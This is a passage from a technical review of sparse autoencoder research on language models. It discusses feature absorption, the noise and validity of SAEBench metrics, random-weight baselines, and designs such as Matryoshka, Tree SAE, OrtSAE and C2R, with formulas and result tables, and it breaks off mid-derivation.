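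SAEs with more absorption did not appear to be more fragile under pruning, though the SAEs compared differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion. The SAEs for Mistral 7B had by far the highest absorption score, 0.43, but magnitude pruning left their SCR unchanged at 0.36. Their TPP fell by more than half, about as much as for Gemma 2 9B, whose absorption score was only 0.10.

The effects of width and L0 are only indirect evidence that absorption and low sensitivity have a common cause. Wider SAEs have more absorption and lower sensitivity, and a higher L0 reduces absorption and seems to raise sensitivity slightly. But wider SAEs also have narrower latents, which may miss similar texts for reasons other than absorption. These cases could be separated by checking, each time a latent fails to activate, whether another latent supplies the missing direction.

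Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to reduce both absorption and brittleness by hiding random tokens during SAE training. At an L0 of 20, this reduced absorption and improved probes on the eight shifted datasets. That would be expected if the two problems had a common cause, but hiding tokens also exposes the SAE to more varied activations, which could help it on new text even if absorption played no part.

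## How far the quality metrics can be trusted

Most claims that one SAE design is better than another rest on SAEBench scores, which often differ by only a few hundredths. Such a small difference is evidence of a better design only if the test gives nearly the same score each time it is run and better SAEs score higher on it. Several of the standard tests fail one or both of these conditions.

### What the tests measure

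The sparse probing score is the accuracy, on new text, of a probe that uses only $k$ latents. (This $k$ is not the number of latents active per token.) The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, has 113 tasks and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which the pruning study used, starts with a classifier trained on biased text, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses only. The test switches off the $N$ latents most closely tied to gender, and the score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy $A$ at predicting profession on balanced text:

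$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 0.9, SCR is a third.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. It switches off the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is that classifier's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other classifiers.

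In automated interpretation, a language model describes a latent after reading text that activates it. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

RAVEL tests whether editing selected latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, copying their values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The overall score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

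### Scoring one SAE five times

In his audit of these tests, Chanin ran each one five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, using a different random seed each time. All the variation in the results therefore came from the tests.

If repeated scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the 95% threshold for a reliable difference is fairly high, at about $3.93s$.

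| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with $N=10$, the average score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010, which gives a threshold of 0.039. Because the threshold is larger than the average score, a single comparison at that setting is almost useless.

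Averaging over several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five, although the paper lists lower figures of $1.6s$ and $1.0s$. The table is only a guide, because the standard deviation of the noise varied among the four SAEs he checked, about threefold for sparse probing at $k=1$ and about eightfold for TPP at $N=50$.

These thresholds account only for scoring noise. Retraining an SAE with a different random seed also changes its score, so comparisons between designs have to allow for both.

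### Agreement with known features

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data (five designs at seven L0 values each) and built synthetic versions of three tests. A typical probing task was to detect whether a certain feature was present.

The table shows how well each test's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their ranking by MCC, which measures how closely decoder directions match the true features. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no agreement, and −1 means the order is reversed.

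| Test | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR looks acceptable at $N=10$, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an ideal SAE with exactly the true features. The agreement also depended on the data, at +0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were more frequent, though Chanin used only five trained SAEs for each variant.

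TPP agreed better with MCC when tested on features too rare to have their own latents. Chanin suspects TPP partly measures how features mix, which would make it a poor guide to whether latents are separate.

Sparse probing did best, but its scores reached a ceiling at $k=16$, where almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It also correlated less well with F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times (+0.31 at $k=1$ and −0.22 at $k=16$). Absorption mainly causes a parent feature's latent to miss cases where it should fire, so a good probing score is weak evidence against absorption.

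In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a real Gemma Scope SAE, which ruins the reconstruction but leaves every activation unchanged. Sparse probing and automated interpretation scores stayed the same, because these scores depend only on when latents fire. The scores that depend on the decoder fell, RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR and TPP to about zero. SCR and TPP can therefore detect a badly broken SAE, even though they are unreliable for comparing working ones.

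### Scores during training

Chanin also tracked four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens of text. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with one of each type using 50 active latents per token and the other using 100. TPP scores at $N=50$ and above fell during training in all four. SCR at $N=10$ fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

Chanin attributes these declines to flaws in the tests. The SAEs could also have become worse, since Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption in ReLU SAEs increased with more training data. But reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretation and overall RAVEL scores all improved in the runs where the declines appeared, and the synthetic results are a separate reason to distrust SCR and TPP.

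This weakens some of the evidence from earlier comparisons. The pruning study used SCR and TPP to show that latents had become less useful. Averaging over layers makes its results less noisy but doesn't resolve the doubt about what the tests measure. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had a large advantage on both absorption and SCR, but the SCR result is now weaker evidence.

A harder test used four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested widths each training step sampled. Chanin trained each version from three seeds and recorded 34 scores throughout training. For each score, he calculated how much of the variation came from the version, the seed and the point in training. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the scores. Pure noise would reach that 20% level less than once in a thousand trials.

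Four of those seven were basic training statistics, such as squared error and the share of live latents. The other three were sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ and the overall RAVEL score. For ordinary sparse probing at $k=1$, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the seed for 71%, so if someone trained each version once and picked the one with the best score, their choice would mostly depend on the seed.

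The four SAEs may differ little in real quality, and if so, even a good test would not separate them clearly. But many published improvements are changes of about this size. Rankings from different tests were also nearly unrelated for these four SAEs, with an average rank correlation of +0.08, compared with +0.44 for the more varied set of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. SAEBench is therefore better suited to comparing very different designs than to tuning a single design.

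### The absorption score

Chanin left out the absorption score because it measures one failure rather than an SAE's overall quality. Karvonen and colleagues do not give a noise figure for it either, so neither study gives the smallest difference in absorption scores that can be trusted.

The choice of main latent for each letter is probably a noisy step in calculating the absorption score. A search with $k=1$ probing makes that choice, and if two latents are nearly tied, another sample of words could reverse it. If a letter accounts for 10% of the words and a different main latent raises its score from 0.2 to 0.6, the SAE's overall score rises by 0.04, which is more than any difference Zhu and colleagues found between TopK and JumpReLU. Nobody knows how often this happens, but until someone scores the same SAEs repeatedly, small differences in absorption are not good evidence for either design.

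The gaps between Matryoshka SAEs and other designs are much larger and occur at several L0 values, so they are less likely to be noise.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic results favoured TopK, also asked whether an SAE needs to learn features to score well on a real language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three kinds of baseline:

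- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions while the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random initial weights while the decoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The fullest comparison covered BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but not Matryoshka or gated SAEs. Smaller comparisons covered TopK and ReLU SAEs. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma.

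| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretation scores were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The frozen versions of TopK were competitive with the trained TopK.

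Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each test. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL, while the frozen decoder came closest on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They also scored significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The remaining differences were not significant, but with three seeds each, this does not show that the baselines are as good as trained SAEs.

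The gap in single-latent probing is small partly because the test has a narrow range. Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 at the same layer for a probe on one entry of the raw residual stream. The frozen decoder improves on that figure by about 60% as much as the trained SAE does. With five latents, the trained SAE is 0.052 more accurate than the best baseline, a gap more than four times Chanin's threshold for scoring noise.

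RAVEL scores barely differed between SAEs at Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, where nearly all were between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing can score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but preserves the others. At Gemma's layer 12, where scores varied more, only the soft-frozen SAEs scored about as well as the trained one. Every SAE with a fully frozen encoder or decoder did significantly worse.

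The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $g$ a true feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,g$$

whose cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted region around any starting direction. That rules out an exact match, but not a substantial partial one, and the encoder is free to learn exactly when the feature is present. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31. It lowered RAVEL to 0.681 and single-latent probing to 0.637, so RAVEL remained fairly high even with little room to learn.

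Measuring cross-seed sharing would detect this kind of SAE. If two soft-frozen SAEs start from different random directions and both move as far towards $g$ as they can, their latents have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. An SAE can therefore score highly on the standard tests even if its directions depend heavily on the seed.

The soft-frozen design came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. But the directions may keep changing long after reconstruction levels off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that reconstruction in a small arithmetic model stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

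### Other random baselines

Other studies randomise the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on random Pythia models often had reconstruction and automated interpretation scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues also obtained high interpretation scores on a random GPT-2, but the latents did not recur across seeds.

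Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on Pythia-1B. Automated interpretation scores were only slightly higher on the trained model than on the random one, but sparse probing and SCR scores were much higher. Part of that gap comes from the models themselves, since a probe on the raw activations was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random one.

No paper seems to directly rebut the frozen-SAE results, but later papers show that some tests do separate trained from random latents. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of how a language model predicts clinical-trial outcomes, trained latents detected 58 clinical attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for a random dictionary of the same size. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that scores based on matching latents to human labels for images were clearly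 lower for untrained SAEs than for trained ones, while some existing metrics barely changed.

Both studies used entirely untrained dictionaries, which are easier to beat than an SAE with a trained encoder or decoder. They support the view that trained latents carry more meaning than random ones, but do not show that the same tests would distinguish fully trained SAEs from those with a frozen encoder or decoder.

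Random controls can also change how researchers interpret a positive result. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the effects of fine-tuning on a language model. A random dictionary detected them equally well, so the paper does not attribute the result to learned features. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the frozen-decoder baseline outside language models, with three seeds per setting.

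### Testing a claimed improvement

A claim that one architecture or regulariser is better should pass four checks:

1. Train each version from several seeds, at least three, on the same data.
2. Compare the versions at equal L0, preferably at several values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend a range of 20 to 200.
3. Check that the difference is larger than the noise from both scoring and training seeds.
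4. Train frozen baselines with the same settings, and check that the new version beats them on the test behind the claim.

The noise has to be measured in the experiment itself. The single-latent probing scores of Korznikov and colleagues' trained BatchTopK SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds. By Chanin's formula, two designs with that much variation and three seeds each would have to differ by about 0.06 to be distinguishable.

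*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) passes the first three checks for a new encoder that compares directions by cosine similarity instead of the usual inner product. At matched L0, mean single-latent probing accuracy over three seeds rose from 0.667 to 0.808, with a spread across seeds below 0.01. Reconstruction and automated interpretation hardly changed, so the evidence supports the claim that the encoder detects concepts better, but not that its latents are better in general. The fourth check would be to train both encoders with frozen random decoders. If the cosine encoder's advantage were just as large, learned decoder directions could not explain it.

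The fourth check matters for absorption too. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure absorption on their frozen SAEs, and the beta version of SAEBench showed that an SAE with many dead latents can appear to have little feature absorption.

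## Nested dictionaries as a remedy for absorption

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven designs in SAEBench. They choose active latents by the same rule as BatchTopK SAEs and differ from them only in the reconstruction loss.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named the design after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the designer chooses a series of group sizes $M = \{m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n\}$, the last of which is the full width. Each group consists of the first $m$ latents, so it contains all the smaller groups. The encoder runs once, but the decoder produces a separate reconstruction from each group, and the loss adds up their errors:

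$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

With a single group, this is the loss of an ordinary SAE. After training, researchers normally use all the latents together.

### Why an inner group cannot leave a hole

Suppose the smallest group has a latent for "starts with S", and the latent for "short" comes later in the order. In the earlier two-latent calculation, with directions $p$ and $c$ and degree of absorption $\delta$, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ on "short". The smallest group has no other latent for this word, so its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$.

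| Absorption on "short" | Error of the inner group | Error of the full SAE | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Half (δ = 0.5) | 1.25 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Complete (δ = 1) | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

The full SAE reconstructs the word perfectly in every row, so an ordinary loss favours complete absorption. The nested loss adds the inner group's error, which doubles if the parent latent does not fire. Complete absorption then gives a lower loss than no absorption only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. A little absorption still lowers the loss under an L1 penalty, but with $\lambda = 0.1$, the best $\delta$ falls from 1 to about 0.05.

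In a BatchTopK SAE, silencing the parent latent frees a slot for another latent. If there are five nested groups, with the parent in the smallest and the child only in the largest, silencing the parent adds an error of 1 to each of the first four reconstructions. A latent that takes the freed slot but appears only in the largest group can improve only the fifth reconstruction, so it would have to remove an error of more than 4 there for absorption to reduce the total error.

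This protection requires the parent latent to first appear in an earlier group than the child latent. Frequent, general features tend to appear in early groups because they reduce a small group's error most. But if the parent and child first appear in the same group, the loss does not protect the parent from absorption.

### Results on stories and on Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children were present. In a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents, the parent latents kept firing, and its decoder directions closely matched the true features.

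Another experiment used a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". The corresponding latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents did not fire on "Lily", because that name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had latents for individual names.

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAEs had 65,536 latents, with inner groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Bussmann and colleagues trained one SAE at each of five L0 values from 20 to 320 and compared them with SAEBench's SAEs, which were trained on the same data in the same order.

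Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and splitting than the other designs. At an L0 of 40, their absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. They also did better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at every L0. They led clearly on SCR and TPP, but Chanin's audit gives reason to discount those two tests.

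At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed slightly less accurately than the BatchTopK SAE, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%. At higher L0 values, the two designs preserved the language model's predictions about equally well. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train because of its extra reconstructions.

Each setting had only one SAE, so the variation between seeds is unknown, but a tenfold difference in absorption is unlikely to be noise. Varying the inner groups also gives good evidence that the nested loss causes the difference. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each group's error by the number of latents it added, which favours the largest group, predictions improved but absorption increased. Using three groups instead of five had the same effects. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further, but made predictions much worse and latents harder to interpret.

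It is less clear how far the benefit extends beyond spelling. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the improvements in absorption concern first-letter properties. Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on models trained on board games, where the state of the board supplies known features. Matryoshka SAEs represented these features about as well as the other designs up to an L0 of 150, and slightly worse above it. An L0 of 150 is unusually high for the chess model, whose activations have only 512 dimensions. The board-game tests did not measure absorption directly, so they don't contradict the spelling results.

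### Hedging in the inner groups

Even without absorption, the inner group in the table has an error of 1 on "short", because it has no latent for $c$. It can reduce this error by tilting the parent latent towards $c$, which is feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore object that nesting exchanges absorption for hedging, since an inner group is in effect a narrow SAE.

They demonstrated the exchange with one parent feature and three children. The parent was present in 25% of samples, and each child in 15% of those. The SAE had four latents, with an inner group of one, and the inner group's error had a weight of $\beta$:

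- With $\beta = 0$, which makes it an ordinary SAE, the parent latent absorbed. Its encoder acquired negative components of the children, which switched it off when they were present.
- When only the inner group's error trained the parent latent, which is equivalent to an infinite $\beta$, the latent hedged. Its encoder acquired positive components of the children.
- With $\beta = 0.25$, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly.

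Each SAE started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows which way the loss pushes an SAE from there. It doesn't test whether an SAE with random starting weights would find the balance. A single value of $\beta$ also can't balance absorption and hedging for every child. When the three children had frequencies of 2%, 20% and 50%, the best $\beta$ was about 0.17, but the parent latent still showed slight absorption for the rarest child and slight hedging for the most common one.

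Chanin and colleagues then trained "balance Matryoshka" SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with BatchTopK, an L0 of 40 and five groups of 128 to 32,768 latents. The largest group had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was that of the next larger group times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and a multiplier of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. Over ten seeds per setting, a multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either on splitting, sparse probing and TPP, and still did well on absorption. SCR scores were better at higher multipliers, which Chanin and colleagues could not explain.

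This result may be compatible with the finding that lower weights on the inner groups bring absorption back, because a mild reduction may help even if a steep one does harm. A multiplier of 0.75 leaves the smallest of five groups with 32% of the largest group's weight, whereas weighting by the number of added latents would leave it with only about 6% for the group sizes used by Bussmann and colleagues. The best multiplier probably also depends on L0, since a lower L0 strengthens the incentive to absorb, but Chanin and colleagues tested only one L0.

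Hedging should be worst for the very general latents that nesting is meant to protect. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post announcing a set of pretrained SAEs, describes one such latent in Gemma 2 2B that responds "very noisily" to prepositions and similar words. The post warns that hedging may damage frequent latents like this one.

### Distilling a core of latents

Nesting preserves general latents within an SAE, but the next training run may not learn the same ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this by carrying selected latents over from one run to the next.

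After each run, the method scores the latents in the smallest group by their estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss. If $g_u$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the activation vector $x_u$ at token $u$, and $d_j$ has length 1, the score of latent $j$ is a high percentile $Q$ (such as the 99th) over many tokens:

$$A_j = Q_u\big(\lvert f_j(x_u)\; g_u \cdot d_j \rvert\big)$$

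The smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score becomes the core. The next run copies the core's encoder directions and freezes them, but reinitializes all other weights. Core latents take part in every nested reconstruction and do not count towards the limit on active latents.

After seven runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and $k=320$, the last two cores shared 197 latents. The researchers then trained new SAEs around these latents at six values of $k$ from 20 to 640. The new SAEs matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs in several SAEBench tests, particularly absorption, but their automated interpretation scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values.

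Freezing the encoder directions might reduce absorption. When a parent latent stays off on "short", this is normally because its encoder has acquired a negative component of the child feature. A frozen direction can't acquire one, but it would keep any gap it already had. Exempting the core from the limit on active latents doesn't seem essential, because the overall trends were similar when core latents counted towards it.

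The evidence that distillation makes latents more stable is weaker. The core directions recur as a result of the method copying them rather than separate runs discovering them. They do appear useful, since an SAE given the distilled core kept using it, while one given a random core of the same size almost stopped. But a core latent's threshold and decoder direction can still change from run to run.

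Reuse also depended strongly on sparsity. In a preliminary comparison, few core latents lasted from cycle to cycle at $k$ values of 20 to 80, while many did at 160 and 320. At 640, training collapsed after the first cycle. The method therefore found reusable latents at a higher L0 than most people use, although these latents could then be reused in sparser SAEs.

### Explicit parent and child latents

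A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but does not record which child belongs to which parent. Two later designs build that relationship into the encoder, so that a child latent can fire only when its parent does.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) gave every latent of a TopK SAE its own small SAE. When a general latent such as "dog" is active, its small SAE activates one sublatent, such as a breed, and adds that sublatent's direction to the reconstruction. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 sublatents and works in only four or eight dimensions, so they add little computation. To keep the general latents meaningful, the loss includes the error from reconstructing with them alone, weighted by 0.1.

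The hierarchical SAE was tested on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with $k=32$ only. It had less absorption than a TopK SAE, its absorption grew more slowly with width, and its reconstruction was better. However, each of the 32 active general latents can also activate a sublatent, so up to 64 units are active per token, compared with 32 in the TopK SAE. A higher L0 reduces absorption by itself, so some of the gain may not come from the hierarchy. The design also doesn't prevent one general latent from absorbing part of another.

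*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges the latents of a single SAE in two or four levels. Each latent below the top level can have a parent at a higher level, and stays off whenever that parent is off. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level. During training, the method periodically moves dead child latents to parents that are active often or reconstruct poorly.

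Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar amounts of absorption and splitting on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and four L0 values from 32 to 80. Both did better than TopK SAEs at every L0, with either two or four levels. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. In smaller SAEs, with about 6,000 latents and an L0 of 8, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but at about 49,000 latents and an L0 of 64, the two were roughly equal.

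Tree SAEs had more dead latents than the other designs, which could make their absorption scores look better than they should. The tree also allows only one parent per latent, so if the "short" latent's parent represents words about size, the "short" latent could still absorb part of "starts with S".

Requiring the parent to fire also doesn't ensure that the two latents are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for time expressions such as "weekdays" and "morning" that fired weakly whenever another latent fired on "Republican" or "Democrat". A test based only on when latents fire would treat the political latent as a child of the time latent. They therefore also check whether both decoder directions align with a linear probe for the child concept. More pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, but some assigned pairs still failed. Such checks have no accepted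 standard, and Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, point out that researchers have not agreed on what a meaningful hierarchy requires.

Not every design aimed at hierarchies reduces absorption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposed Matching Pursuit SAEs to extract hierarchical structure. In the GPT-2 comparison, these SAEs reconstructed best but had more absorption and splitting than TopK.

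### Other sparsity levels and sparsity rules

Nested dictionaries reduced absorption throughout the L0 ranges tested on language models, from 20 to 320 with BatchTopK and from 32 to 80 with TopK. The advantage probably matters most at low and moderate L0, because absorption in other designs falls as L0 rises. The clearest evidence across several seeds is at an L0 of 40.

The benefit does not depend on BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 used plain TopK, and those on the artificial tree used ReLU with an L1 penalty. This fits the derivation, in which an inner group loses accuracy when a parent latent does not activate, regardless of which sparsity rule turned it off.

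McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also combined nesting with JumpReLU in *Gemma Scope 2*, which provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They added a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). The release shows that nesting is practical with JumpReLU at a large scale. Measuring how much nesting reduces absorption in these SAEs would require comparable SAEs trained without the nested loss, because the training also penalized latents that fire too often.

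## Regularisers tested across architectures and sparsity levels

Unlike a Matryoshka SAE, which changes what the latents have to reconstruct, a regulariser adds a term to the loss or alters the training data and leaves the encoder and sparsity rule unchanged. In principle, researchers could use the same regulariser with any backbone at any L0, but they have tested each one on only a few of these combinations. OrtSAE, C2R and masking have the most evidence on absorption at matched L0.

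### Pushing decoder directions apart

Absorption makes decoder directions more alike. In the two-latent calculation, the clean directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular. After complete absorption, they have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise this similarity directly. For each latent, their loss finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction and squares the similarity:

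$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \in C(i),\; j\neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Comparing every pair of latents would be too slow for a wide SAE, so at each training step the method shuffles the $m$ latents into random groups, usually of 8,192, and compares each latent $i$ only with others in its group $C(i)$. With 65,536 latents, any two share a group in about one step out of eight.

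If the child latent has absorbed a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the squared similarity between the two is $\delta^2/(1+\delta^2)$. This is 0.2 at half absorption and 0.5 at complete absorption, but close to zero when $\delta$ is small. On a ReLU SAE, absorption lowers the L1 penalty in proportion to $\delta$, so a little absorption would still lower the total loss. On a TopK SAE whose $k$ leaves room for both latents, absorption has no such benefit, and even a weak penalty on squared similarity should prevent it. A ReLU SAE would therefore be a harder test than the BatchTopK SAE that Korznikov and colleagues used.

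OrtSAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had lower absorption than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs across eight L0 values from 25 to 130. At an L0 of 70, the reported drop is 0.17, or 65%, which implies a fall from about 0.26 to 0.09. However, an appendix gives absorption of 0.15 to 0.20 for OrtSAE at the same layer and L0, depending on group size.

The table shows their results at layer 20 of two models, also at an L0 of 70. "Similarity" is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's.

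| Design | Gemma 2 2B: similarity | Absorption | Variance explained | Llama 3 8B: similarity | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.704 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.762 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.722 |

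OrtSAE roughly halved absorption in both models and explained almost as much variance as BatchTopK. But the Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than OrtSAE, even though their latents' directions were more similar to one another. Separating the directions therefore removes one sign of absorption without fully removing the cause. Jin and colleagues similarly object that OrtSAE acts only on the latents' directions, while absorption is a fault in when latents fire.

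Applying the penalty every fifth step at five times the weight adds 4–11% to training time. In the same comparison, Matryoshka SAEs took 15% longer to train than BatchTopK SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues also report that 9% of OrtSAE's latents were unlike any latent in a BatchTopK SAE, and they interpret these as newly discovered features. Only 1.5% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents were unlike any in OrtSAE. Some of the unmatched OrtSAE latents may be dead, since a dead latent pointing in a roughly random direction would easily count as unlike any BatchTopK latent. When Jin and colleagues trained their own OrtSAE on the same layer, 4.6% of its latents never fired, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK.

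### C2R: similarity weighted by activity

C2R, short for cross-sample consistency regularisation, starts from the same nearest neighbours but also considers how the two latents fire across a batch. Let $F_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations on every token in the batch, and $j(i)$ the latent with the most similar decoder direction. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert F_i \rVert_2 + \lVert F_{j(i)} \rVert_2\big), \qquad \rho_i = \max\big(0,\; \cos(d_i, d_{j(i)})\big)$$

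The factor $\rho_i^2$ is zero for latents with perpendicular directions, so unrelated latents add nothing to the penalty, however often they fire. The bracket contains each latent's norm over the batch, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. Jin and colleagues chose this norm to reverse the preference for absorption that they prove for L1 and TopK.

Suppose a batch contains 100 words that start with S, 20 of which are the word "short", and every feature has strength 1. Without absorption, the parent latent fires on all 100 words and the child latent fires on the 20 instances of "short". With complete absorption, the parent latent fires only on the other 80 words, and the child latent fires at 1.41 on the 20 instances of "short".

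| Absorption on "short" | Sum of activations (L1) | Sum of batch norms | Batch norms after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 120 | 14.5 | 0 |
| One third (δ = 0.33) | 114.4 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Complete (δ = 1) | 108.3 | 15.3 | 7.6 |

The L1 penalty falls as absorption increases, while the batch norms end up higher than they started. A norm of this kind rises slowly for a latent that already fires often, so letting the parent latent fire on another 20 words adds less to the penalty than making the rarer child latent fire more strongly.

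The batch norms do not favour a perfectly clean solution, though. Their sum is lowest at one-third absorption. In general, the lowest point is at

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

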